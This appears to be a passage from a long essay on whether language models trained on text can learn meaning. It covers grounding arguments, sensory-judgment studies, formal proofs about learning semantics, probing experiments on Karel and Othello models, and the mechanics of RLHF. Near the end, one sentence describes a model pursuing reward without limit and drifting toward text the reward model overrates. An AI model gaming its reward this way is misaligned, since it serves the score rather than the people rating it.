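Other replies add something to the relations among words. In *Putnam's Paradox* (1984), the philosopher David Lewis argued that some interpretations are better than others because they use distinctions that exist in nature. Trees really are bigger than mats, whereas the shuffled "is bigger than" is only a list of pairs that someone drew up to make the sentences true. Putnam argued against such replies that a claim about which distinctions exist in nature is just another sentence, which one can reinterpret like the rest. Lewis responded that these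 distinctions constrain interpretation whether or not anyone writes a sentence saying so. A causal theory similarly holds that "cat" refers to cats because cats, and not mats, played a part in how people came to use the word.

Putnam's argument applies to people's sentences as much as to a model's. Putnam rejected the conclusion that people's words refer to nothing in particular, and counted it against the realist philosophy that seemed to lead to it. If people's words do refer, something other than relations among sentences must make them refer. Perception and action are obvious candidates. Causal history is another, and a model's words might share that history with people's words.

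### Matching words to the world by their structure

The computer scientist Anders Søgaard goes further than Piantadosi and Hill and argues that a learner could probably work out even what words refer to from raw text. He notes that words used together tend to refer to things that occur together. Someone who describes a hiking trip is likely to mention a mountain, a trail and camping, so the pattern of the words resembles the pattern of the things. If the resemblance is close enough, there may be only one good way to match the words to the things.

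An invented example shows how this could work. Three unknown words, A, B and C, differ in how people use them. The difference is 1 between A and B, 3 between A and C, and 4 between B and C. A camera records three colors with the same set of differences: 1 between red and orange, 3 between red and blue, and 4 between orange and blue. Of the six ways to pair the words with the colors, only the one that makes A red, B orange and C blue preserves the differences. If all the differences had been equal, all six pairings would have worked.

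Putnam's shuffle fails here because the learner decided in advance which relation to match, namely how different the colors look. The learner needs a reason for that choice, because the words would fit three towns on a straight road just as well as they fit the colors, if the first two towns were 1 mile apart and the second and third were 3 miles apart. A real vocabulary has tens of thousands of words and is much less likely to fit the wrong things by accident, but the learner still has to compare it with something.

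Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, collect evidence for the hypothesis that vectors derived separately from text, images, sound and brain recordings share an underlying geometry. In one study they review, Aho and colleagues gave a program the matching words and images for a few concepts. They then gave it two new words and two new images, and it chose the pairing that best preserved their similarities to the known concepts. It was right about 80% of the time with 21 known concepts and about 90% with 83. Søgaard also used known pairs to learn a mapping from the vectors of an image-recognition system to those of BERT. For about two thirds of the new images, the correct word was among the 100 nearest of some 79,000 candidates.

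Schnaus and colleagues used no paired words and images. With ten categories of objects, there are about 3.6 million ways to match words to images, few enough for a computer to check them all, and the best match was up to 100% correct. A version that could handle more data correctly labeled 51.1% of the pictures in a standard set of ten categories, where guessing would get 10%. This is close to Bender and Koller's test with separate collections of text and photographs, and it suggests that the task is possible without captions. Telling a dog from a truck is still much easier than counting how many dogs are jumping. A model that has only text cannot do this matching because it has no pictures.

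Ramidi and Scharp nevertheless think that a text-only model's words are grounded. They argue that the patterns in the text need only have been caused in the right way by patterns in people's experience of the world, so a model's words can refer even if the model never discovers the match between the two. In one of their own examples, the English and Portuguese words for "dragon" both have vectors close to those for "serpent" and "monster", although dragons do not exist, so alignment does not prove reference and their account depends on the causes. They also warn that some of the shared geometry could arise because most of the methods process data in similar ways, or because all the data come from humans on Earth.

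### The case for senses and action

Harnad's solution to the symbol grounding problem gives the learner its own connection to things. In his account, a learner picks out horses using two kinds of inner representation. One is a kind of copy of what reaches the eye, which lets the learner judge whether two things look alike. The other keeps only the features that separate horses from everything else, which the learner discovers through trial, error and correction. The name "horse" attaches to these features. This also limits Putnam's shuffle, because a learner who calls horses "horse" and mats "mat" whenever it sees them cannot be following an interpretation that swaps the two.

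Later writers argued that meaning requires more than perception. In *Experience Grounds Language* (2020), Yonatan Bisk and colleagues argued that utterances are meaningful because people share experience of the world, including physical action and social life. Brenden Lake and Gregory Murphy argued in 2021 that models trained on text match people's judgements of how similar words are, but lack the perceptual content, goals and beliefs that go with the words. For example, a thirsty person who asks for a cup can recognize one and wants to drink from it, but knowing that "cup" is similar to "mug" doesn't enable a model to recognize a cup or make it want to drink.

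Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, make the same point by comparing language to a codebook that speaker and listener both have. Each word is an index to an entry. Text contains the indices and the relations between them, but a person's senses supply the entries. A text-only model would then have to guess what an entry contains from how its word relates to other words.

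Some psychologists hold that people understand a word by partly re-creating the experiences that go with it. Words for actions activate parts of the brain that control movement, and damage to the motor cortex can impair how people process such words. In this tradition, Arthur Glenberg and David Robertson's theory ties meaning to the actions that objects allow. Trott, in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*, points out that if people must re-create experiences in this way to understand language, it seems fair to deny from the outset that text-only models understand it, or at least that they do anything equivalent to what people do.

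Even if people cannot understand "kick" without their motor cortex, something else might understand it in another way. Piantadosi and Hill define a postage stamp by its relations to paying, attaching and delivering. A defender of embodiment would reply that people do those things with their hands and feet, so the definition depends on bodily experience. Both descriptions can be true of how people learn the word, so the two sides do not contradict each other here. The open question is how much of what people know about stamps, or about anything else, is recorded in text.

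### Color and the other senses

Philosophers since Locke have doubted that someone who had never seen colors could understand them, so color is a natural place to look for what text leaves out. In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) compared BERT and two similar text-only models with human color vision. They used the 18 most common names that 51 Americans had given to 330 color samples. They placed each color in a standard space whose three dimensions run from dark to light, green to red and blue to yellow, where the distance between two colors corresponds to how different they look. From each model they took a vector for each name, averaged over many sentences such as "the skirt is red".

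Abdou and colleagues first ranked all pairs of colors by similarity, once by the vectors and once by the color space. The best agreement for BERT was 0.26, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 means identical rankings. At that level, the two rankings agree on which of two color pairs is more alike roughly 63% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers then trained a simple formula to predict a sample's position in the color space from the vectors of its names. This did much better, explaining about three quarters more of the variation than the same procedure did with the colors shuffled.

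So text contains information about how colors look, but the result is weaker evidence about language models than it may seem. Simple counts of neighboring words explained nearly as much in the second test, with a gain of 70 to 72 percentage points compared with 76 for BERT. The formula also had the color coordinates to learn from, which helped it a lot. Larger versions of BERT did better than smaller ones. Color names that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" or "Black Death", matched vision less well, presumably because people don't use these phrases to describe how something looks.

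Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities*, gave GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 descriptions of pairs of stimuli, asked how similar people find them, and correlated the answers with human data. The best correlations were 0.92 for pitch, 0.89 for loudness, 0.89 for color, 0.57 for consonants, 0.54 for taste and 0.42 for the sound of musical instruments. The consonant result is better than it looks, because judgments from two halves of the human group correlated at only 0.46. The pitch and consonant results are unlikely to come from memorized published results, since both sets of human data were new.

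The models even reproduced listeners' tendency to hear notes an octave apart as especially similar. When Marjieh and colleagues asked for color names in Russian, GPT-4 divided what English speakers call blue into *siniy* and the lighter *goluboy*, as Russian speakers do. But each prompt included three human ratings as examples, and the colors came as codes for the amounts of red, green and blue, which a model can compare to work out a good deal about color similarity. The three highest correlations were all for stimuli that numbers can specify, so part of the success may come from knowing how numbers relate to sensations. That is still knowledge about perception, and the models got it mostly from text.

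People blind from birth provide a human comparison. They judge the similarity of colors much as sighted people do and know a good deal about the colors of objects, according to studies that Abdou and colleagues cite. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues found that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow, but both groups inferred that two bananas are more likely to share a color than two cars are, and gave similar reasons. Xie and Alanwar report that blind and sighted people also agree in most respects about what animals look like, and differ most on color.

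These findings are strong evidence against the view that people must see colors to know anything about them. They do not show that text is enough, because blind people have four other senses, handle objects such as bananas, and live among people who tell them about what they see. Conversation seems to be a better source for why things have the colors they do than for what those colors are, perhaps because sighted people rarely mention that a banana is yellow.

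### Where models and people diverge

Color and pitch have an orderly structure that people have written about at length. In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) tested about 4,400 words of all kinds, from "flower" to "justice". They compared ratings from four models with those that large groups of people had given in earlier surveys. The ratings covered 18 features. Seven were not specifically about sensing or moving, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six concerned the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it, and five concerned actions with parts of the body. At first the models kept replying that they had no body, so Xu and colleagues changed the question to how much human beings experience each thing.

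They then asked whether a model's ratings differed from a person's more than two people's ratings differed from each other. The table gives the number of features for which they found no credible evidence that the model's ratings differed more.

| Model | Trained on images | Other features (of 7) | Sensory features (of 6) | Motor features (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Yes | 7 | 4 | 2 |
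| GPT-3.5 | No | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | Yes | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | No | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Defenders of embodiment would predict this decline from left to right. Xu and colleagues suggest two explanations: people may seldom describe movements in writing, or knowledge of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first is right, text could teach more about movement if people wrote about it more often. Their title slightly overstates the result. When they averaged ratings over people, GPT-4's ratings correlated with the human ones at 0.76 for touch and 0.66 for hand and arm actions, so it recovered a good part of both.

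These models date from 2023. A later comparison, *Exploring Multimodal Perception in Large Language Models Through Perceptual Strength Ratings* (2025), also found that larger models' ratings of sensory features are closer to people's. However, GPT-4o gave higher ratings than people did for hearing, touch and sensations inside the body.

A different method shows a much wider gap between models and people. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to list whatever came to mind for 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the answers into four categories: sensing and moving, feelings and other inner states, social life, and verbal associations. For each category, they checked whether the nouns that drew many such answers from people also drew many from models. The best model's correlation with people was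 0.38, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. Models listed more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did, and they resembled one another more than they resembled people. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones.

Abstract words such as "justice" are among the best examples for the relational view, because they have no visible referent. Still, people connect them with feelings and remembered situations much more than models do. But when Chlapanis and colleagues asked the models to rate how strongly words relate to things such as emotion, touch and morality, the best model reached 0.76, against about 0.87 for people. The models evidently have much of this information but do not use it when they answer freely. The first associations that come to mind are also a questionable measure of meaning, since a lawyer and a child would list different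 things for "justice" and could still understand each other. Post-training explains some of the difference between models and people, since base models were moderately closer to people.

### What images and robots add

If the senses supply what text lacks, models that also train on pictures should do better, particularly on visual features. Xu and colleagues found some support for this. GPT-4 improved most over GPT-3.5 on the features that people associate most closely with vision. The strength of this association accounted for 70% of the variation in improvement between those two models, but only 26% between PaLM and Gemini.

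Other results cast doubt on the role of images. Marjieh and colleagues found that GPT-4's advantage over earlier models was about as large for pitch, taste and consonants as for color, and images can hardly have taught it about pitch. Abdou and colleagues found no major difference when they tested two early models trained on images or video as well as text. In Xu and colleagues' own work, DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, performed about as well as GPT-4. Isolating the effect of images would require comparing models that are otherwise identical, but GPT-4 differed from GPT-3.5 in many ways besides its training on images.

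A camera also does not guarantee that a model will use what it sees. Xie and Alanwar gave six models that process both images and text conflicting evidence from the two. A well-known rule says how much weight each source should get. If the reliability of a source is r, the weight of the image should be

w(image) = r(image) / (r(image) + r(text))

An image four times as reliable as the text should therefore get a weight of 0.8. As the reliabilities changed, the models shifted their weights in the right direction, but only 11 to 82% as much as the rule requires. Many answers copied the text.

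Xie and Alanwar also tested programs that control a robot from camera images and a written instruction. One program carried out the instruction in 97% of trials when nothing else in the scene indicated what to do. In other scenes, the objects were arranged in a way that had always gone with one particular task during training. When Xie and Alanwar changed the instruction in those scenes, the program never carried out the new one, because it had learned to act on the arrangement and ignore the words. A second program followed the new instruction in 28% of trials and completed neither the new task nor the usual one in 42%. A robot can therefore see, act and do what it was asked, yet have learned little about what the request meant.

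General-purpose language models can now control a body. In *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (November 2026), Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, had several of them control a simulated humanoid in ten tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that a language model's words can only lead to more words. It is not evidence about what text alone can teach, because current models like these also train on images and undergo extensive post-training. The 39 failures are not necessarily failures to understand either, since someone who knows what "put the cup on the shelf" means may still drop the cup.

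A robot's success is evidence about meaning only if the test varies the words separately from the scene. If a robot faces a red cup and a blue cup, and changing "red" to "blue" in the instruction reliably changes which one it picks up, then its use of those words depends on the colors of the cups. If this also works with new objects in new arrangements, the robot has much of the grounding Harnad wanted for the word "red", though Searle would still deny that it understands anything. The test is also hard to extend to words like "justice", which don't refer to anything a robot can see or handle. Their meaning would still have to come mainly from their relations to other words and to what people feel and do.

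## What training on text alone can recover: proofs and experiments

If meaning depends largely on relations among words, as Piantadosi and Hill argue, then how much meaning a learner can get from text depends largely on how many of those relations it can recover. Researchers can prove what is recoverable under stated assumptions about a language and the people who write it. They can also train a small model on records of an artificial world, such as a board game, and compare what it learns with that world, which they know completely.

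### Learning from assertions

Programmers often write lines such as "assert x == 3", which stops a program if x is not 3. They usually expect these assertions to hold, so reading many of them gives a learner evidence about which expressions have the same value. Bender and Koller conceded that the unit tests containing such lines might partly ground Java. Merrill, Goldberg and colleagues (2021), in *Provable Limitations of Acquiring Meaning from Ungrounded Form*, asked how much meaning a learner could recover from assertions in the best case.

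Their learner can pick any two expressions and any context, meaning the text before and after an expression, and ask whether the two have the same value there. It always gets a true answer, which is far more help than real code gives. To "emulate" the language, the learner must assign each expression a code, so that a second procedure that sees only the codes and the context can tell whether the values are equal:

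⟦e | κ⟧ = ⟦e′ | κ⟧ exactly when δ(μ(e), μ(e′) | κ) answers yes

Here ⟦e | κ⟧ is the value of expression e in context κ, μ is the procedure for asking questions and assigning codes, and δ is the procedure for comparing the codes.

Merrill and colleagues prove that this is always possible if the language is strongly transparent, which means that each expression has the same value wherever it can occur. Arithmetic without variables is an example, because "2+6" is 8 both on its own and in "2+6+4". The learner goes through all possible strings, shortest first, and queries whether each one equals the expression. The expression's code is the position of the first match. For "2+6", the answers are no from "0" to "7" and yes at "8". The search for "5+3" also stops at "8", so the two expressions get the same code, while "4+5" gets a different one. The search always ends because every expression equals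 itself. The learner can then tell whether any two expressions in the language are equal, without having to link "8" to the number eight.

This method fails for variables. The value of "x" is 2 after "x = 2" and 5 after "x = 5", so a position in one fixed list can't represent it. A code could take the context into account, but Merrill and colleagues construct a family of languages for which no code works. The languages differ only in a hidden number M. Each program contains a number n and defines a function, leq(), that returns True if n is less than M. Suppose a learner checks whether leq() equals True for n = 10, 1,000 and 1,000,000, and finds that it does each time. M could be infinite, in which case leq() always equals True. But M could also be 1,000,001, in which case the two expressions differ for every larger n. The learner has to stop checking at some point, and wherever it stops,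 some value of M makes its codes wrong.

Merrill and colleagues conclude that assertions do not necessarily provide enough information to emulate understanding, which supports Bender and Koller. But their proof is weaker evidence about grounding than this suggests, because a learner that could run the programs without looking up M would be no better off. Each run also tests only one value of n, and a finite amount of evidence can't settle infinitely many cases, whether it comes from text or the senses. The definition of emulation also allows no mistakes. If only numbers up to a million matter, the learner needs only about 20 questions, because each one can halve the remaining range.

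The paper does not claim to prove anything about natural languages, but it suggests that they are, if anything, harder than code. English isn't strongly transparent, because the meaning of words like "she" and "here" depends on context. *Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (2022) tests whether this matters for trained models. Removing strong transparency from an artificial logic language, with everything else unchanged, made the models substantially worse at emulating its meaning. Context-dependent expressions therefore make learning harder in practice, even for a learner that doesn't have to be perfect.

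### Entailment from the probabilities of sentences

Most writing contains few explicit assertions that two things are equal, but writers have other habits that could reveal meaning. *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) showed how such habits could reveal entailment. A sentence x entails a sentence y if y is true in every possible situation in which x is true.

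They start with speakers who choose at random among the sentences they believe. In an invented example, a third of the speakers have two cats, a third one and a third none. The only sentences are "I have two cats", "I have a cat" and "I have no cat", and each speaker says two sentences in a row. People with two cats have two true sentences to choose from, and everyone else has one.

| First sentence | Second sentence | Probability |
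|---|---|---|
| I have two cats | I have a cat | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| I have two cats | I have two cats | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| I have a cat | I have two cats | 1/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/12 |
| I have a cat | I have a cat | 1/12 + 1/3 = 5/12 |

After "I have two cats", a speaker is as likely to say "I have a cat" as to repeat "I have two cats", because anyone who can truthfully say they have two cats can also truthfully say they have a cat. After "I have a cat", a speaker is more likely to repeat it than to say "I have two cats", because some of these speakers have only one cat. For speakers who behave this way, x entails y exactly when p(xy) = p(xx), where p(xy) is the probability of saying x and then y.

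Nobody talks like this, so the main theorem uses a more realistic speaker, based on the philosopher Paul Grice's account of conversation. These speakers try to be informative and brief. The probability that a speaker with beliefs w produces a text z is proportional to

exp(α · I(z; w) − c(z))

where I is how much z tells the listener about w, c is the cost of producing z (its length, for example), and α is the weight the speaker gives to being informative. The listener absorbs everything, so a redundant sentence conveys no information at all. Under these assumptions, x entails y exactly when

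p(xy) / p(x$) = p(yy) / p(y$)

The symbol $ marks the end of a text. The left side compares the chance of adding y after x with the chance of stopping there, and the right side makes the same comparison after y itself. Repeating y adds no information, so if y is just as unlikely after x, then x must already have conveyed what y says.

The theorem shows that a learner could discover from text which sentences follow from which. As with the shuffled intents, the learner still could not tell what any sentence is about, but a conceptual role theorist would count knowing these inferences as knowledge of meaning.

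However, the learner must know the probabilities exactly. Merrill and colleagues estimate that counting sentences in a corpus would work for four-word sentences with about 10¹⁰ training sentences, roughly what GPT-3 had. Ten-word sentences would take about 10¹⁷, ten million times as many. A language model can assign probabilities to sentences it has never seen, but the formula uses p(yy), the probability of a sentence occurring twice in a row. Such repetition is rare in real writing, so ordinary training provides few examples from which a model could learn to estimate p(yy) well. In a tiny artificial language with only three possible situations, even a simple model that predicted each utterance from the previous two could tell entailed pairs from others better than chance. Merrill and colleagues later published a correction because the equation can also hold when y nearly contradicts x.

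A more general theorem in the same paper drops the assumption that speakers follow Grice. It assumes only that any difference in the semantic relations between sentences changes the probability of at least one text. A perfect model of the text then contains those relations in some form, but the theorem gives no formula for extracting them.

Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, tried the formula on real models, from GPT-2 to Llama-2. They took logarithms to get a score:

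score = log p(xy) − log p(x$) − log p(yy) + log p(y$)

According to the theory, the score should be near 0 if x entails y and higher if it does not. On four broad collections of sentence pairs, the score distinguished entailed pairs from others better than chance, but entailed pairs tended to have higher scores, the opposite of the prediction. The models thus tended to give a sentence a higher probability when the text before it already implied it. This reversed pattern was stronger in models that were better at predicting text, and it grew stronger during training. The scores went in the predicted direction for sentences that tested "and" and "or".

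The likely reason is that people are much more redundant than Grice's speakers. Merrill and colleagues searched several kinds of text for sentences that the previous five sentences implied. These made up at least 0.24% of sentences in Wikipedia and 1.88% in a collection of news articles, whereas the theory predicts around one in 100,000. Many were repetitions, and others summed up or drew a conclusion. For example, after describing in detail what was wrong with some oysters, a restaurant reviewer added, "Fairly disappointed in the oysters." Repetition alone probably does not explain the reversal, because a version of the test designed to allow for repetition was reversed too. The researchers suspect explanations are responsible, since people often give their reasons before stating the conclusion.

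The reversal weakens the evidence for learned entailment. The researchers could tell which way to read the score because people had already labeled the sentence pairs. Without such labels, anyone relying on the theorem would usually have got the answer backwards. An entailed sentence also tends to share a topic with the sentence before it, so a model might assign it a high probability because the words are related, without representing the entailment. The researchers compared the score with a baseline based on sentence length, which does not rule out an effect of related words.

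### The robot's unseen steps

Computer programs avoid some of these problems because it is clear what they do. Bender and Koller thought that a model could learn what programs do from unit tests only if its developer had equipped it to interpret the tests. Jin and Rinard (2023), in *Emergent Representations of Program Semantics in Language Models Trained on Programs*, tested a model that had not been equipped in this way. They used Karel, a teaching language whose programs steer a robot around a grid. Five commands move the robot forward, turn it left or right, and put down or pick up markers.

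The training text contained 500,000 random programs, each six to ten commands long. Each program came after five starting grids and the grids that it turned them into. The model trained from scratch to predict the next token of this text. By the end of training, 92.4% of the programs it wrote for new sets of grid pairs turned every starting grid into the right final one.

The text shows the grid before and after a program runs, but never in between. Suppose the robot starts out facing north and the program is "move, turnRight, move". The robot goes one square north, turns east and goes one square east, but the text doesn't show the grid after the first move or after the turn. Jin and Rinard define a program's meaning as the sequences of states it goes through from every possible start, which differs from Bender and Koller's definition.

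They looked for the unseen states with probes. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. These probes were trained to read the robot's position, its direction and whether an obstacle was in front of it after each command the model wrote. The best probe had a combined accuracy of 82.3%. During the second half of the model's training, the probes' accuracy rose along with the model's ability to write correct programs.

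But the activations might contain only a list of the commands so far, and the probe, trained on examples of the correct states, might have learned to work out where those commands lead. To check, Jin and Rinard gave the commands new meanings without changing the programs or the activations, and trained new probes to read the states that would then result. In one version, they swapped left and right, so the robot in the example would end up one square north and one square west. In the other, they reassigned all five commands, so that "turnRight", for instance, meant moving forward. If the activations held only a list of commands, a probe should learn the new meanings as easily as the original ones.

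| Probe | Original meanings | Left and right swapped | All commands reassigned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 63.2% | 57.3% | 53.1% |
| One-layer network | 79.1% | 76.7% | 66.7% |
| Two-layer network | 82.3% | 80.6% | 76.1% |

Every probe did best with the original meanings, which is good evidence that the model had learned something about what the commands do. But the most powerful probe lost only 6 points when all the commands changed, so it must have learned much of how to interpret the commands itself, and its 82.3% overstates what the model had learned. Swapping left and right is a less revealing test because it mostly mirrors the robot's path, and a probe could also easily read the mirrored path from a model that tracked the true one.

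Jin and Rinard also trained probes to read states that the program had not yet reached, and suggested that the results indicate "a notion of intent during generation". The evidence for this is weak. Two commands ahead, the best probe was right 77.3% of the time, but assuming that the robot's state would stay the same was right 75.6% of the time. One command ahead, that assumption was right more often than the probe, 83.9% of the time compared with 79.2%.

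The training text included inputs and outputs, so Bender and Koller could say that it went beyond pure form. Still, ordinary next-token prediction was enough, without any special mechanism for interpreting them. The probes found information about the robot in the model's activations, but did not show whether the model used it to choose its next command.

### Changing the board inside the model

Researchers can test whether a model uses a state by altering that state inside the model and seeing whether the model's predictions change to match. Li, Hopkins and colleagues did this with the board game Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022). Players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. A move is legal only if it traps opposing discs in a line between the new disc and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change color. Whether a move is legal therefore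 depends on the current colors of discs that may have flipped several times.

Li and colleagues trained a small model, Othello-GPT, on Othello transcripts that recorded only where the players had placed their discs, with no rules or description of the board. After the model had trained on 20 million random legal games, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time. This was not memorization, because the error rate was still 0.02% when they chose one of the four possible first moves and left every game that began with it out of the training data.

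A probe could read the color of each square with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 25% for an untrained network. Li and colleagues then adjusted the model's activations until the probe read one disc as the opposite color, let the model finish its computation and compared its predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Counting both illegal moves predicted and legal moves missed, the model made 0.12 errors on average with the edit, compared with 2.68 without it. The edits worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. The model could not have seen a game leading to such a board, so its predictions must have depended on the board it represented.

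The probes in this experiment were small neural networks. Linear probes, which only take a weighted sum of activations, had error rates above 20%, so Li and colleagues concluded that the model's representation of the board was not linear. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) showed that it was linear. The model recorded squares as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than as black or white, so the labels switched on every turn. With these labels, a linear probe was up to 99.6% accurate. Nanda and colleagues could then flip a disc in the model's representation by adding a single vector at each layer, which left an average of 0.10 errors.

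They also found that, from about the middle of a game, the model often had the legal moves right at an earlier layer than the complete board. When few squares are still empty, there may be a simpler way to tell which of them are legal. Editing the board still changed the predictions correctly late in the game, so the model seems to use both the board and a simpler method.

Later work suggests these results don't depend on one small network. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models, including versions of Llama and Mistral, on Othello. The models learned similar features of the board, and they report up to 99% accuracy in "unsupervised" grounding, a stronger result than one that depends on labeled boards.

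### Street maps and orbits

Predicting legal moves well is not by itself good evidence that a model tracks the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a game in which two players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random and keeps no record of the game still chooses a legal next move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are seldom full.

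They propose two stricter tests. The first checks whether a model accepts the same continuations after different sequences that lead to the same state. In a city with a regular grid, for example, going north and then east leads to the same corner as going east and then north, so the model should accept the same onward routes after both. The second test uses sequences that lead to different states. Some continuation, possibly a long one, should be valid after one sequence but not the other, and the model should recognize this difference.

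Vafa and colleagues trained models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. The models almost always predicted a legal next turn and usually found the shortest route between two intersections. Their activations also appeared to encode the taxi's current location. But the models did poorly on stricter tests, and the street maps that the researchers reconstructed from their predictions looked little like Manhattan. Some streets ran in physically impossible directions or passed over other streets. When the researchers introduced detours, the models could no longer navigate reliably. Probing only for the taxi's location would have greatly overstated how well the models had learned the street map.

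In Othello, the model trained on random games passed the stricter tests, while one trained on championship games failed. Championship games, like efficient taxi routes, cover only some of the possibilities. The random games were far more numerous and included positions that skilled players would avoid, so training on them may have led the model to learn the rules more fully.

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave trained models a few examples of a new task whose answer depended only on the state, and examined how the models generalized. In Othello, one such task is to predict a label, 0 or 1, assigned at random to each board. A model that relies on the board should give the same label to any two games that end in the same position, and often different labels to games that end in different positions. The models instead tended to treat different boards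 alike if they had the same legal next moves.

This is compatible with the edits to Othello-GPT. Those edits changed which moves the model predicted, so it did use the board for the task it was trained on. The newer test shows that a model may not rely on the same state when it learns another task. Vafa and colleagues also point out that if several different states can be read from the same activations, a probe cannot show which one the model is using.

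Their best-known experiment concerns planets. They trained a model on simulated orbits until it could accurately predict positions even in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it further on a small number of examples to predict the force of gravity on a planet, which in Newton's theory is

F = G · m₁ · m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that would produce them, they found nonsensical laws that bore no resemblance to Newton's and changed with the sample of solar systems.

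Vafa and colleagues compare the model to the astronomer Johannes Kepler, who could predict where planets would be from the shapes of their orbits but did not have Newton's explanation. Kepler's ellipses are a coherent description of how planets move, and a model that had learned them would not need to represent forces. It might then produce a different makeshift answer for each sample when asked about forces. The result is therefore strong evidence that the model had not learned Newtonian mechanics, but weaker evidence that it had learned nothing systematic about orbits.

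*From Kepler to Newton*, a reply from February 2026, examines why the forces failed to emerge even in a model the size of GPT-2 trained on 20 billion tokens. It connects the failure to inductive biases, the tendencies that lead a learner to one pattern rather than another when both fit the data. If these biases explain the failure, a learner with different ones might find Newton's law in the same orbits, and the failure would not show that the law can't be learned from positions alone.

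### Whether a recovered state is meaning

Researchers train a probe on correct answers. Jin and Rinard supplied the robot's true positions and Li and colleagues supplied the true boards, so one could say that the researchers made the connection between the model and the world. Putnam's objection applies here, because the same activations fit more than one interpretation. If one rotated an Othello board by 180 degrees, every legal game would still be legal, so one can't tell from the transcripts whether "A1" is the top left corner or the bottom right. One also can't tell whether the players are using plastic discs, coins or pixels.

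The edits show, however, that an interpreter does not supply everything. Othello-GPT's predictions depended on its internal board before anyone looked for one. Researchers named the squares, but the model already contained the pattern by which changing a square makes some moves legal and others illegal. Nanda and colleagues' discovery supports this, since the model divided the discs differently from the way researchers first looked for. Nobody has shown such a dependence for the robot programs, so the probes may be reading a state that the model does not use.

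Othello is an unusually favorable case for conceptual role theory because a disc is defined by its effects on the game, and a coin would do just as well. A model that tracks all these effects arguably knows everything about a disc that matters to the game. A street map, however, is supposed to represent a particular place. Even a perfect map recovered from taxi directions would fit a full-size replica of Manhattan as well as Manhattan itself. A causal theorist would say that it is a map of Manhattan because the directions came from there. By the same reasoning, the models' inaccurate maps are also maps of Manhattan, just as a bad sketch of a friend is still a sketch of that friend. A model's internal state can therefore refer to something without representing it accurately, and Vafa and colleagues' tests measure only accuracy.

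Bender and Koller's definition of meaning requires a communicative intent, so none of these states counts as meaning under it. Jin and Rinard's programs and most of Li and colleagues' games were generated randomly, without any such intent. A model could therefore recover every position of the robot and every disc on the board without learning anything about intent.

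## Whether human feedback teaches only acceptable wording

Human feedback, unlike randomly generated programs and games, comes from people who want something from a model's answers. A rater will usually reject an answer that says a camper could stuff a sweater with water, because water runs out through knitted cloth. A model trained on many such judgements might learn some of what the raters know.

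A skeptic can reply that raters see and reward only text, and that nobody pours water into a sweater during training. The rater knows why an answer is bad, but the training procedure records only that one text did worse than another. On this view, the model learns which combinations of words people accept. After a question about pillows, for example, people prefer "sweater" with "leaves" to "sweater" with "water". Bender and Koller's octopus would be in the same position if A began to score its messages. It would learn to send messages that A liked better without ever having seen a coconut.

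Raters can change a model's wording in two ways. They can teach it to open with a friendly sentence and put its advice in a numbered list, or they can teach it to write "leaves" where it would have written "water". Only the second change affects how the camper sleeps. Much of the evidence for the skeptic's thesis is about tone and format, so it bears less on how a model chooses between fillings.

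### From comparisons to a reward

Developers usually begin by training a base model on example answers to typical requests. This stage is called supervised fine-tuning, or instruction tuning when the requests are instructions. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text now consists of good answers. After this stage, the model writes two answers to the same request, and a rater chooses the better one.

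A reward model learns to predict these choices. It is usually a language model altered so that it produces a single number, r, for each answer. The numbers predict choices by the formula

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r_A − r_B), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

If answers A and B have the same reward, the predicted chance that a rater prefers A is 50%. If A's reward is 3 higher than B's, the chance is 95%. Training adjusts the rewards to fit the raters' choices as well as possible. The predictions depend only on the differences between rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would change nothing.

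In the last stage, the language model writes many answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model that pursued the score without limit might drift toward strange text that the reward model happens to overrate. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving far from the starting model, and maximize

average of r(y) − β · average of log(π(y) / π_ref(y))

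Here π(y) is the probability that the new model gives to answer y, π_ref(y) is the probability under the starting model, and β sets the size of the penalty. Both averages are over the new model's own answers. The best possible solution is

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

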